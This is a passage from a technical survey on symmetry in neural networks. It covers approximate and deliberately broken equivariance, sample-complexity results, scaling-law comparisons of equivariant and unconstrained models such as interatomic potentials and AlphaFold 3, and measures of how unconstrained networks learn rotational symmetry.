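Many symmetries are only approximate. Smoke rises in much the same way wherever it enters a room, but walls and uneven heating affect its path. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Symmetry Budget* when such a symmetry is still worth assuming in a simple case, a linear layer for lists under cyclic shifts. In their model, the true matrix is a shift-equivariant matrix plus a departure of size ε, and the training outputs contain noise of size σ.

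For a list of four values, the shift-equivariant layer has four weights. With n examples its expected error is about ε² + 4σ²/n, since it can never learn the departure. An unconstrained layer can learn it but has to estimate 16 weights, so its error is about 16σ²/n. The unconstrained layer is better once n exceeds 12σ²/ε², which is 300 examples for σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. For lists of d values, the threshold is

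n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

Halving the departure quadruples the number of examples needed before the unconstrained layer wins.

One might expect a partly broken symmetry to call for a partly constrained layer. A layer equivariant only to shifts by two places has eight weights. If the departure has no particular structure, this layer misses two-thirds of it on average, so its error is about (2/3)ε² + 8σ²/n. That is exactly two-thirds of the equivariant layer's error plus one-third of the unconstrained layer's, so it can never beat both. Mohammad and colleagues prove that the best choice is always one of the extremes in such cases. (Their proof includes a smaller term that they call convex. As printed it is concave, which is what the result needs.)

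The result changes if the departure from the assumed symmetry respects a smaller group. In a simulation of this kind with lists of 12 values, the fully equivariant layer was best up to about 50 examples, an intermediate layer was best from 80 to 2,500, and the unconstrained layer was best from about 5,000 upward. Small nonlinear networks showed a similar switch from equivariant to unconstrained, but Mohammad and colleagues do not claim that their formula holds for large image networks.

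The calculation also assumes that a model is used on the same kind of inputs it was trained on. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) trained models on a limited range of orientations and tested them on all rotations. With an exact symmetry, the equivariant model's error fell from 0.80 to 0.44 as the training set grew, while the unconstrained model's rose from 1.70 to 2.25. Even when the symmetry was badly broken, the equivariant model did about as well as the unconstrained one. Imposing a false symmetry can thus do less harm than imposing none when a model is used on unfamiliar orientations.

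### Breaking a symmetry on purpose

*Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* describes two ways to view a task like the square's: either the network lacks some information, or several outputs are equally valid.

An extra input can supply missing information. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) used the gradient of the training error to find which input would help. For the square, it found four equally good candidates, of orders 2 to 5. The simplest behaves like x² − y², which changes sign under a quarter-turn but not a half-turn, so a value of +1 could mean "wide" and −1 "tall".

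The extra input can also be the same for every example, which reduces the symmetry of the whole model. *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) uses this to get models with different symmetries from one architecture. For example, a network for sets of four values is equivariant to all 24 reorderings. If it also receives a fixed table listing each entry's left neighbour in a circle, it is equivariant only to the four cyclic shifts, because only those leave the table unchanged.

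If several outputs are equally valid, the network can pick one. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, proposed for this purpose the relaxed equivariance that canonicalisation also relies on. In general, it requires only that

f(gx) = ρ(g′)f(x) for some g′ in g·Stab(x),

where Stab(x) is the set of transformations that leave x unchanged. If a square turns by 30°, its rectangle may turn by 30°, 120°, 210° or 300°. The drawback is that the model always picks the same rectangle for a given square and never offers the other.

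Lawrence and colleagues instead make the probabilities equivariant, so that p(ρ(g)y | gx) = p(y | x). The model can then output either the wide or the tall rectangle, each with probability one half. Their method improved models of magnetic spins and models that generate graphs.

Adding random noise to the input has a similar effect, because a square with noisy corners has no symmetry. But *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) notes that the network then has to learn that many different noise values lead to the same output. Where possible, the paper replaces the noise with a small set of symmetry-breaking inputs. For the square, the values +1 and −1 would be enough. For some continuous groups, including rotations of the plane, the paper proves that any scheme based only on the input's symmetry needs infinitely many symmetry-breaking inputs.

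### Relaxing the constraint and learning how much to keep

A designer can also weaken the constraint on the layers by adding an unconstrained part:

L(x) = L_equivariant(x) + α · L_unconstrained(x).

The number α sets how far the layer may depart from the symmetry. Some methods keep the unconstrained part, while others reduce α to zero during training so that the finished model is exactly equivariant. The added layers make the network larger and slower to train. In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) found that they increased one network from 2 to 9 million parameters and the time for each pass through the training data from 28 to 98 seconds. To reduce this overhead, the paper instead adds a *positional encoding* (a signal that does not turn with the object) to the input and fades it out during training.

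They compared these options on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes that mostly stand upright. All versions used Rapidash, a network introduced in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025):

| Version of Rapidash | Accuracy on upright shapes | Accuracy after random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| Orientation supplied as an input, also in use | 88.0% | 14.8% |
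| Unconstrained layers, removed by the end of training | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Positional encoding, faded out | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The version that keeps the extra input gains about four points by using regularities in orientation, such as tables usually standing on their legs, and fails when those regularities don't hold. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) uses the term *distributional symmetry breaking* for cases where an object's orientation doesn't change what it is, but some orientations are much more common than others. The two versions that end up equivariant gain no more than the variation between training runs.

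Fading out the encoding had a much larger effect on an older network, raising its accuracy from 67.5% to 79.6%. The shapes there were randomly rotated in both training and testing, so the symmetry was correct and the constraint must have made training harder. A stronger network gained almost nothing.

Relaxed layers can also reveal which symmetries a task has. In a *relaxed group convolution*, each transformation has its own weight, and all the weights start out equal. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) proves that when such a network learns to map x to y, it keeps the symmetries that x and y share. When the network had to turn a square into a rectangle, the weights for the four rotations by multiples of 90° were no longer all equal, and the network was equivariant only to half-turns. When the target had no symmetry, all four weights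 differed. *Relaxed Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2024) extends the method to rotations and shifts in space.

However, a model can be asymmetric even when its data is symmetric. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (2026) explains when a model that is too small for its task has to treat equivalent inputs differently.

### Text and other data without a known group

These remedies start from a symmetry that holds at least roughly. For text, nobody knows of a useful group that acts on the whole input and preserves its meaning. Reorderings of the words form a group, but they can change the meaning, as when "the dog bit the man" becomes "the man bit the dog". Language models therefore add positional encodings, which break the transformer's equivariance to reordering.

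Changes to a text that preserve its meaning rarely form a group. Replacing "big" with "large" preserves the meaning of "a big house" but not of "my big sister". Many sentences can have the same paraphrase, so paraphrasing lacks the inverse that a group requires. The meaning-preserving permutations of the set of all possible texts do form a group, but specifying it would require already knowing which texts mean the same thing.

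A group can still be useful for organising a language model's internal representation, even if it is not a symmetry of the text. *All You Need Is Non-Commutative Words* (2026) encodes text with 8 × 8 unitary matrices, whose product depends on their order, just as the meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words. The experiments covered only text classification, not generation.

A particular language task can have a symmetry group even though language as a whole does not. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) defines an orbit as the set of rewritings that the task treats as equivalent. For example, the 24 orders of the options in a four-option multiple-choice question form an orbit, and the letter of the correct answer has to move with its option. According to *Twin Worlds* (2026), earlier work on language mostly used such symmetries to test models or to train them on reordered inputs.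 *Twin Worlds* treats a violation as a sign that the model should decline to answer. Designers can also build in the symmetry so that the order of the options doesn't affect which one the model chooses, although rewording the question still could.

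## Whether built-in symmetry saves data and compute

When a task has the assumed symmetry, a network with that symmetry built in doesn't need examples to learn it. Mathematicians have worked out how many examples this saves for simple models. For large networks, researchers have to measure the saving and count the extra computation that many equivariant layers need.

### Guaranteed savings in simple models

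Early theoretical work showed only that symmetric models have better worst-case guarantees. Building in the symmetry could still gain nothing if ordinary training found nearly symmetric functions anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, ruled out this possibility for linear models with what they believe was the first proof of a strictly positive gain.

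The proof starts from an identity that holds for any model f, linear or not. Suppose all transformed versions of an input are equally likely, the true function has the symmetry, and the label noise is independent of the input and has mean zero. Then replacing f with its average over the group lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the difference between f and that average.

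The function's outputs for the four orientations of a small picture were 10, 12, 34 and 24. If the correct answer is 23 for all four, the squared errors are 169, 121, 121 and 1, with a mean of 103. The average output, 20, has a squared error of 9. The difference, 94, is the variance of the four outputs, so it would be the same for any other correct answer. Under these assumptions, averaging a trained model's predictions over transformed copies of an input never increases the mean squared error, and reduces it whenever the model isn't already symmetric.

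For linear models, Elesedy and Zaidi calculated how large the gain is after training. Suppose a model with d inputs learns by least squares from n examples, with Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ². If n is greater than d + 1, averaging the trained model over the group lowers its expected error by

σ²m/(n − d − 1),

where m is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of linear functions. A linear function of four values that is invariant to cyclic shifts can depend only on their total, so the shifts remove three of the four dimensions. With 25 examples and σ = 1, the unconstrained model's expected error, beyond the noise itself, is 4/20 = 0.2, and averaging removes 0.15 of it.

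For a linear model, the saving depends on how many dimensions the symmetry removes, not on how many transformations the group has. All 24 reorderings of the four values remove the same three dimensions as the four shifts, so the larger group saves no more. A reflection that reverses the sign of one value removes one dimension and saves 0.05. The same formula applies to equivariant layers. A shift-equivariant layer from four values to four has 4 free weights instead of 16, so m is 12.

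The gain shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, because with enough examples a linear model learns the symmetry by itself. With fewer examples than input variables, the data don't determine the function, and averaging helps even if the labels contain no noise.

### Multiplying the data or lowering the dimension

Linear functions are a very small class. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied a much larger one, the smooth functions on a compact space such as a sphere. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. In the invariant version, the similarity of two points depends only on their orbits. The expected error, beyond the noise, is then proportional to

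(σ² vol(M/G)/n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

M is the space of inputs, and M/G is the space of orbits, in which all versions of an input count as one point. M/G has volume vol(M/G) and dimension d. The number s measures how smooth the true function is (roughly, how many derivatives it has) and must exceed d/2. Tahmasebi and Jegelka assume that the true function is invariant, that the group is compact and acts smoothly, and, for simplicity, that the training points are evenly spread. They prove that no other method can improve the worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

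A finite group divides the volume by the group's size and leaves the dimension unchanged, so at best it acts like multiplying the number of examples by that size. For quarter-turns of a globe about its axis, the volume falls to a quarter, which has the same effect on the formula as four times as many examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) gives a similar result for finite groups, in which the gain approaches the group's size only as the number of examples grows.

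A continuous group also lowers the dimension. If the function on the globe is invariant to every rotation about the axis, it depends only on latitude, so d falls from 2 to 1. For s = 2, this raises the exponent from 2/3 to 4/5. Ten times as many examples then divide the error by 6.3 instead of 4.6, so the advantage over an ordinary kernel grows with the amount of data.

In general, d equals the dimension of the input space M minus the dimension of the group, plus a correction when every input has a continuous symmetry of its own. The exponent therefore improves substantially only if the group's dimension is large relative to that of M.

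These results apply only partly to neural networks. Some very wide networks behave like kernel methods, but the networks people use in practice often don't. The formulas also cover the number of examples but not the amount of computation. The comparison is between an invariant method and the same method without invariance, not one that uses data augmentation.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarise it, attempts to build human knowledge into a model often lose in the long run to general methods with more computation, because large models can learn the same structure from data. Applied to symmetry, the argument is that an ordinary network has to learn what rotation does only once, while an equivariant network has to run its special layers every time it is used. Those layers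 are often slow on hardware designed for large, plain matrix multiplications.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why an equivariant network may need fewer training steps even when data is unlimited. The paper describes learning as narrowing down a set of candidate functions, and an equivariant network starts with a smaller set.

Scaling laws make the disagreement measurable. In many experiments, the error L of the best model that a given amount of training compute C can produce follows a power law,

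L = F/C^γ,

where γ is the *scaling exponent*. (Researchers measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations.) If symmetry only lowers F, the advantage is a constant factor, and an unconstrained model can make up for it with a fixed multiple of the compute. If symmetry raises γ, the multiple grows without limit. According to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, the common view is that the choice among capable architectures affects only F.

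### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues chose a task with an exact symmetry and practically unlimited data. A physics simulator produced 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects move under gravity and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. The direction of gravity is an input and rotates with the scene, so the task is equivariant to all rotations, reflections and shifts.

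They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant network that also uses attention. Some of its features have 16 components and can encode points, directions and rotations. Comparing two similar designs helped isolate the effect of symmetry. Both networks, however, had some built-in structure, since they were equivariant to reordering and moved each object as a rigid whole.

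Both networks' errors followed power laws in training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The exponent was 0.268 for the ordinary transformer (95% confidence interval 0.213–0.284) and 0.236 for the equivariant one (0.212–0.267). These intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment gives no evidence that symmetry changes the exponent. But the equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary transformer at every compute budget. With an exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error.

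Some of that advantage may not translate into shorter training time. Brehmer and colleagues counted the operations that an ideal implementation would need. In practice, two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. If it took ten times as long per operation, most of the 13-fold saving would disappear.

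In a second experiment, they fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network's lead was much larger on small datasets. Data augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer trained on the same data thousands of times, because each scene then appeared in thousands of orientations. When each scene appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network kept its lead.

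The two networks also differed in how best to use additional compute. According to the fitted laws, ten times as much compute is best used to train an ordinary transformer about twice as large on five times as much data, but an equivariant one almost five times as large on twice as much data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant network may represent free motion and gravity with very few parameters and need many more only for the details of collisions. They acknowledge that one task and two architectures can't settle the general question, and that they tested only up to about a millionth of the compute then used for the largest language models.

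### Four networks and 34 million molecules

A year later, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reported a very different result for interatomic potentials. They trained four kinds of message-passing network to predict energies and forces directly. Each was trained on 34 million molecules, using each molecule only once, and tested on 27,000 others. One network was unconstrained and processed raw relative positions. The others were a version of EGNN with several vectors per atom; GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles; and eSEN, whose features include higher-order tensors.

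The exponents and intervals in this table are theirs, and the last two columns follow from the exponents:

| Network | Scaling exponent (95% interval) | Fall in error with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 (0.141–0.143) | 28% | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.173 (0.169–0.178) | 33% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 (0.252–0.257) | 44% | 15 times |
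| eSEN | 0.403 (0.401–0.406) | 60% | 5.6 times |

Using ten times the compute multiplies the unconstrained network's error by 10^(−0.142) = 0.72 and eSEN's by 10^(−0.403) = 0.40. If these trends continued, any fixed multiple of eSEN's compute would eventually be too little for the unconstrained network to match eSEN's error.

The exponents for data and for model size rose in the same order. They went from 0.31 for the unconstrained network to 0.75 for eSEN when data was the bottleneck, and from 0.28 to 0.82 when model size was. Unlike Brehmer and colleagues, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that all the networks should divide additional compute about equally between model size and data. When they measured training time on identical hardware, the higher-order networks again had the steeper curves. Slow equivariant layers therefore don't undermine this result, though they might undermine the one for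 colliding objects.

Training a network to be symmetric did not have the same effect as building the symmetry in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network with a symmetry loss that compared its predictions for five randomly rotated copies of each molecule with the correctly rotated answers. The data exponent rose slightly and the model-size exponent fell, but the compute exponent didn't change. Because each training step processed six molecules instead of one, the network needed about six times the compute to reach the same error. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried only one kind of symmetry loss.

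Augmentation did matter when data was scarce. With 1% of the molecules and 100 passes through them, the unconstrained network began to overfit and its error stopped following the power law. Augmentation restored the power law with the same exponent as before, about 0.14. eSEN's exponent also stayed the same, so the gap between the two networks continued to widen. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations lowered its error by a constant factor, but adding more rotations soon stopped helping.

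### What the exponents may be measuring

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers shouldn't leave a model to learn symmetry by itself. Their results show convincingly that architecture can change the exponent, but they are weaker evidence that symmetry causes the change.

Three of the four networks respect rotation exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. The exponents of the unconstrained network and EGNN differ by only 0.031, so most of the variation is between networks with the same symmetry. GemNet-OC passes only invariant scalars but scales much better than EGNN, which passes vectors. This is probably because GemNet-OC's messages depend on four atoms at once and contain angles, while EGNN's depend on two. Within eSEN, the exponent also improved when the maximum tensor order rose from 2 to 4, which adds angular detail but no extra symmetry.

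The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that n atoms have about 3n coordinates, while rotations have only three dimensions. Their training molecules average 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula, lowering d from 81 to 78 raises the exponent from 0.667 to 0.675 if s = 81, but the measured data exponent more than doubled, from 0.31 to 0.75. The formula concerns kernels, so it needn't apply exactly, but the discrepancy suggests that something besides the smaller space of orbits contributes to the effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh call for a new theory to explain it.

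The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. It got worse as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added layers, while the equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 to 16 layers. Plain message passing can lose information with depth for reasons unrelated to rotation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because their training became unstable as they grew, so the comparison didn't include the design that proponents of the bitter lesson would favour.

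Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also assumed, when they fitted the compute exponents, that the *irreducible error*, the part that would remain with unlimited data and compute, was about zero. Suppose an error falls from 1.0 to 0.5 with ten times the compute, and 0.2 of it is irreducible. The exponent is 0.30 if one ignores the irreducible part, but 0.43 for the rest of the error, which falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The comparison could therefore be distorted if the networks had different irreducible errors. This objection is not very strong here, because a separate fit that let the irreducible error vary also put it near zero for all four networks and gave similar compute exponents. The larger uncertainty is whether the trends continue beyond the model sizes tested, since each model had to fit in the 40 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor.

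### AlphaFold's change of design

The best-known case against built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, a protein structure model that replaced AlphaFold 2's equivariant architecture with data augmentation. Accounts of the reason differ. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2026), in *How simple can you go?*, attribute the change to engineering complexity.

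The second reason could hold even if an equivariant network were more accurate for the same data and compute, since a simpler network is easier to modify and its developers can adopt new hardware and software without rewriting special layers. AlphaFold 3 also differs from its predecessor in other ways, including the range of molecules it covers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. The change does show that a leading model can do without built-in rotational symmetry.

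### Unconstrained potentials in 2026

Interatomic potentials offer closer comparisons. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, scaled up PET, a network that applies a standard transformer to the neighbourhood of each atom. They also estimated how hard each symmetry is to learn. They assumed that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström, and counted how many transformed copies of a structure would cover all possibilities at that resolution:

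| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |
| Shifts of a crystal with a repeating cell 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Rotations of a neighbourhood with a radius of 4 Å | about 20,000 |
| Inversion through a point | 2 |

The figure for rotations is the number of squares 0.1 Å wide that would cover a sphere with a radius of 4 Å. A molecule in open space has infinitely many possible shifts. These rough estimates explain why nearly all current potentials, including those called unconstrained, have reordering and shifts built in. Only rotation and inversion require few enough artificial copies of the data to be left to training. A large dataset reduces the need for these copies because it already contains similar neighbourhoods in many orientations.

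PET matched the best equivariant potentials. On Matbench-Discovery, the benchmark of crystal stability, a version with 730 million parameters had an F1 score, which balances missed stable crystals against false alarms, of 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. It also had the lowest error on a measure of crystal vibrations, 0.119 compared with 0.170 for eSEN and 0.125 for NequIP. Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's predictions over a grid of rotations for this benchmark, but they report that the averaging significantly affected only the measure of how well PET found the atoms' resting positions.

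On SPICE, a collection of molecules, a version of PET with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. Its force error for drug-like molecules from the PubChem database was 3.53 meV/Å, compared with 4.21 for eSEN. eSEN predicted forces better on the other two sets, water and amino acids in solution. Bigi and colleagues also timed the models on structures of several sizes and found that PET offered an excellent compromise between accuracy and speed.

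PET did need more training, with three times as many passes through the SPICE data as eSEN, because it had to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry. But each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues, who developed PET, estimate from the models' speeds that the total computation was about the same. They note that further tuning and better software could change this comparison in favor of either model.

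Eissler and colleagues went further towards a general-purpose design. They adapted an existing transformer that treats every pair of atoms as a token, and trained it on about 30 million structures, showing it two randomly rotated and reflected copies of each. Its average force error on held-out structures was 29.9 meV/Å, compared with 42.5 for PaiNN and 32.1 for SpookyNet, two older equivariant models. SpookyNet's test was, if anything, easier, because its training data could include other shapes of the same molecules. The transformer's inputs still included the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change. Despite the model's low force error, the energy diverged in simulations of larger structures.

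### Small datasets

The usual intuition is that built-in symmetry helps most when data is scarce, and another experiment by Eissler and colleagues fits this. On a standard benchmark of four small molecules, their transformer had an average force error of 3.5 meV/Å when trained only on the benchmark's data. NequIP, an equivariant network, had an error of 1.6. Pretraining the transformer on the 30 million structures reduced its error to 2.6, and Orb, another unconstrained model with extensive pretraining, reached 1.7. The unconstrained models needed a great deal of other data to approach the accuracy that NequIP reached with a small dataset. The transformer ran about 18 times as fast as NequIP, although the two networks differ in much more than symmetry.

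Gerhartz and colleagues found the opposite on QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules and their properties. They compared their transformer, which uses local canonicalisation to give every atom its own axes, with the same kind of network trained with data augmentation instead. The augmented network had the lower error on the smallest training sets, but the equivariant one improved faster and overtook it as the data grew. They note that earlier work with another architecture and dataset had shown the same pattern.

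This is consistent with Elesedy and Zaidi's result, which compares a model with its own average over the group, not with a separately trained network. Under their assumptions, averaging the augmented network's predictions over all rotations would lower its error further. It is unclear why augmentation did better at first. One possible reason is that local axes can turn abruptly when atoms move slightly, so similar neighbourhoods give the network different inputs and it needs many examples to learn that they are similar. If so, augmentation's early advantage would come from this way of imposing symmetry and might not appear against networks that use tensor products.

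### How the findings could fit together

Most of these results are consistent if built-in symmetry produces two kinds of saving. The first is that the network does not have to learn rotation. Bigi and colleagues' estimate of 20,000 orientations suggests that learning it is a large but limited task, which a network can complete with enough data, augmentation or prior training. The saving would then be roughly a constant factor, like the factor of two for colliding objects. It would matter a great deal for a small dataset but could be too small to notice in a system such as AlphaFold 3, whose developers also valued simplicity and speed.

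The second saving would come from features that describe geometry well. Angles, higher tensor orders and messages that depend on many atoms could make the task easier and so raise the exponent. Equivariant networks happened to have more of these features in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison, but unconstrained networks can have them too. In PET, attention lets each message depend on all the atoms in a neighbourhood, whereas a message in their unconstrained network depends on only two. That would explain why PET can match eSEN even though their unconstrained network fell further behind with every increase in compute.

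This explanation remains a hypothesis. Bigi and colleagues compared finished models and did not measure PET's scaling exponent, so PET could still fall behind at larger scales. A direct test would train the same network with and without rotational symmetry on the same data, over several orders of magnitude of compute, and record both training time and FLOPs. The two scaling curves would be parallel if symmetry gives a constant-factor improvement and would diverge if it changes the exponent. Canonicalisation suits this test because it adds the symmetry without altering the network's layers, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left such methods for future work.

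## How networks learn symmetries that were not built in

PET, an interatomic potential without built-in rotational symmetry, matches the best equivariant potentials on several benchmarks. It must therefore have learned from randomly rotated examples most of the symmetry that equivariant architectures guarantee. Researchers study this kind of learning by transforming a network's inputs and recording how its outputs and internal features change.

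In an early example from image recognition, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) that networks learn many transformed copies of the same feature, connected by symmetric weights. InceptionV1, an image network whose convolutions build in equivariance to shifts but not rotations, has a family of neurons that each detect curves at a different orientation. If the weight between two such neurons depends only on the angle between their orientations, the weights follow the pattern that a group convolution enforces. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a hand-built set of curve-detecting neurons that responded much like InceptionV1's own across a range of radii and orientations.

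Inspecting neurons in this way does not measure how far the whole network departs from the symmetry. For an ordinary trained network, that departure has to be measured, because theory gives bounds only in special cases. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) derives such bounds for networks that keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of single values.

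### Measuring the error over an orbit

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, transform an input x in every possible way, run the network on each version, and undo the transformation on each output. If the network is exactly equivariant, all the results are the same. The *equivariance error* A_α is their standard deviation:

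A_α(f, x)² = ⟨‖ρ_α(g⁻¹)f(gx) − m‖²⟩ = ⟨‖f(gx)‖²⟩ − ‖m‖², with m = ⟨ρ_α(g⁻¹)f(gx)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for an average over the group, and α is the irrep by which the output should transform. Take the function f(x, y) = (2x, y), which should output a vector but doubles only one coordinate. For the input (1, 0), quarter-turns give:

| Turn | Input | Output | Output turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
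| 0° | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 180° | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 270° | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The average of the last column is (1.5, 0), and each entry is 0.5 away from it, so A = 0.5. When the output should be invariant, the outputs don't need to be turned back. For the small picture with outputs 10, 12, 34 and 24, A is the square root of 94, or about 9.7.

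A function that always outputs zero also has A = 0, so a low value means little unless the predictions are accurate too.

For continuous groups such as rotations, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) proposes a local measure, the rate at which the turned-back output changes at the start of a rotation. As the input (1, 0) turns through an angle θ, the turned-back output of the function above is (1.5 + 0.5 cos 2θ, −0.5 sin 2θ). This point moves around a circle of radius A = 0.5 at 1 unit per radian, and that speed is the Lie derivative.

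The Lie derivative obeys the chain rule, so researchers can split it into contributions from each layer to find where a network loses the symmetry. But it is only a proxy for the error over the whole orbit. A classifier could give the same correct label when an upright picture is tilted slightly, and still give the wrong one when the picture is upside down. The measure also doesn't apply to quarter-turns, because it relies on infinitely small transformations.

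### Sorting features by irrep

Nobody prescribes how the hidden features of an unconstrained network should transform, so there is no ρ to turn them back with. Domina and colleagues instead split a feature's average squared size over the orbit into one part for each irrep:

⟨‖t(gx)‖²⟩ = Σ_α B_α(t, x).

B_α is called the *character projection* because it is computed from the characters of the irreps, which are the traces of the matrices ρ_α(g). For quarter-turns, it amounts to a Fourier transform of the feature's values around the orbit. The outputs 10, 12, 34 and 24 have an average square of 494. The constant mode accounts for 20² = 400 of this, so by this measure the function is 81% invariant, although it was not designed to be. The mode that changes sign with every turn accounts for 4, or 1%, and the two remaining modes for 90, or 18%.

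B_α measures which kinds of information a feature carries, but not whether its components are arranged correctly. For example, each component of (2x, y) varies over the orbit as a coordinate of a vector does, so B_α classes the output as 100% vector even though its equivariance error is 0.5.

Domina and colleagues prove that averaging over a finite grid of rotations gives the exact average over the infinite group of rotations in space, for features up to a chosen tensor order.

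### How an interatomic potential learns rotation

They applied both measures to PET, which they trained from scratch to predict energy, forces and stress. Training ran for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) on a very diverse collection of atomic structures. Stress describes the forces that stretch or squeeze the repeating cell of a crystal, and consists of a scalar and an order-2 feature. PET output forces and stress directly, so it had to learn their symmetry too.

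The equivariance error was smaller than the model's total error for all three outputs, with a median ratio of 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. Removing the equivariance error would improve accuracy by less than these ratios, because the squares of the errors add up. If the ratio for forces were 31% for every structure, averaging the predictions over all rotations would reduce the error to √(1 − 0.31²) of its original size, a reduction of about 5%. The same calculation for energy gives a reduction of about 0.5%. This agrees with Bigi and colleagues' finding that averaging PET's predictions significantly affected only one part of their benchmark.

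The symmetry developed in stages during training. A PET model with random weights has a strong bias towards scalars, and for about the first 20 epochs all its outputs were mostly scalar, even the forces. Then the scalar part of the forces dropped abruptly and the vector part became dominant, while the non-scalar errors in the energy fell almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only around epoch 200. After these transitions, the outputs gradually came closer to the correct symmetry. The equivariance error of the stress rose at first because the early predictions were close to zero and therefore trivially symmetric.

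PET receives the distance and relative position of each neighbouring atom, which are a scalar and a vector. A small network then processes each neighbour separately and produces some higher-order features. It cannot produce pseudovectors (such as cross products) or pseudoscalars, because a pseudovector requires at least two different vectors and a pseudoscalar requires three. These features appear only after attention has combined several neighbours, and they remain weak.

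Features for pairs of atoms keep more high-order detail than features for single atoms. After the model combines the results of its message-passing layers, the features are mostly scalar, with little above order 2. Separate nonlinear layers for energy, forces and stress then build richer features again, and a final linear layer, the *readout*, selects the parts used for each output.

Domina and colleagues take this to suggest that the usual limit of order 1 or 2 in equivariant networks is justified for most features, but that higher orders might be worth computing for pairs of atoms in some layers.

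They also tried to correct the readout after training. With the earlier layers fixed, they chose new readout weights to minimise

(squared error, averaged over the orbit) + γA²,

where γ sets the importance of symmetry. Both terms are quadratic in the weights, so a formula gives the best ones after a single pass through the training data. For most outputs the equivariance error fell only modestly, which suggests that training on random rotations had already come close to the best possible readout. For the scalar part of the stress it fell by half, while the prediction error rose by less than 1%. The model had begun to learn the stress late, and its training on that output was incomplete.

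The results were broadly similar for a network that labels particle tracks in a liquid-argon detector. Most of its labels stayed the same under rotation. The labels that changed were mainly on small structures that the network classified unreliably in any orientation.

### What the architecture makes hard to learn

Energy, forces and stress all have low tensor orders. Domina and colleagues gave PET two harder tasks to test whether it could also learn outputs that its early layers barely represent.

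In one experiment, PET had to predict a pseudoscalar, a sum of triple products a · (b × c), for 1,000 slightly distorted and differently oriented copies of a small handed molecule. It made no progress for about 120 epochs. Then pseudoscalar and related features appeared in several layers at once, and the error fell steeply. Domina and colleagues compare this to *grokking*, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Here, however, the training error was also high until the transition. They suggest that features which start out weak receive only weak training signals, so they grow slowly until they are strong enough to reinforce themselves.

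The other task was to predict the order-8 part of the electron density around each atom. PET failed completely, with its error staying flat for 2,000 epochs. Its predictions shrank towards zero, and this shrinkage also lowered its equivariance error. Replacing the distances and relative positions in the input with spherical harmonics up to order 2 didn't help, but with harmonics up to order 4 or 8 the same network learned the task.

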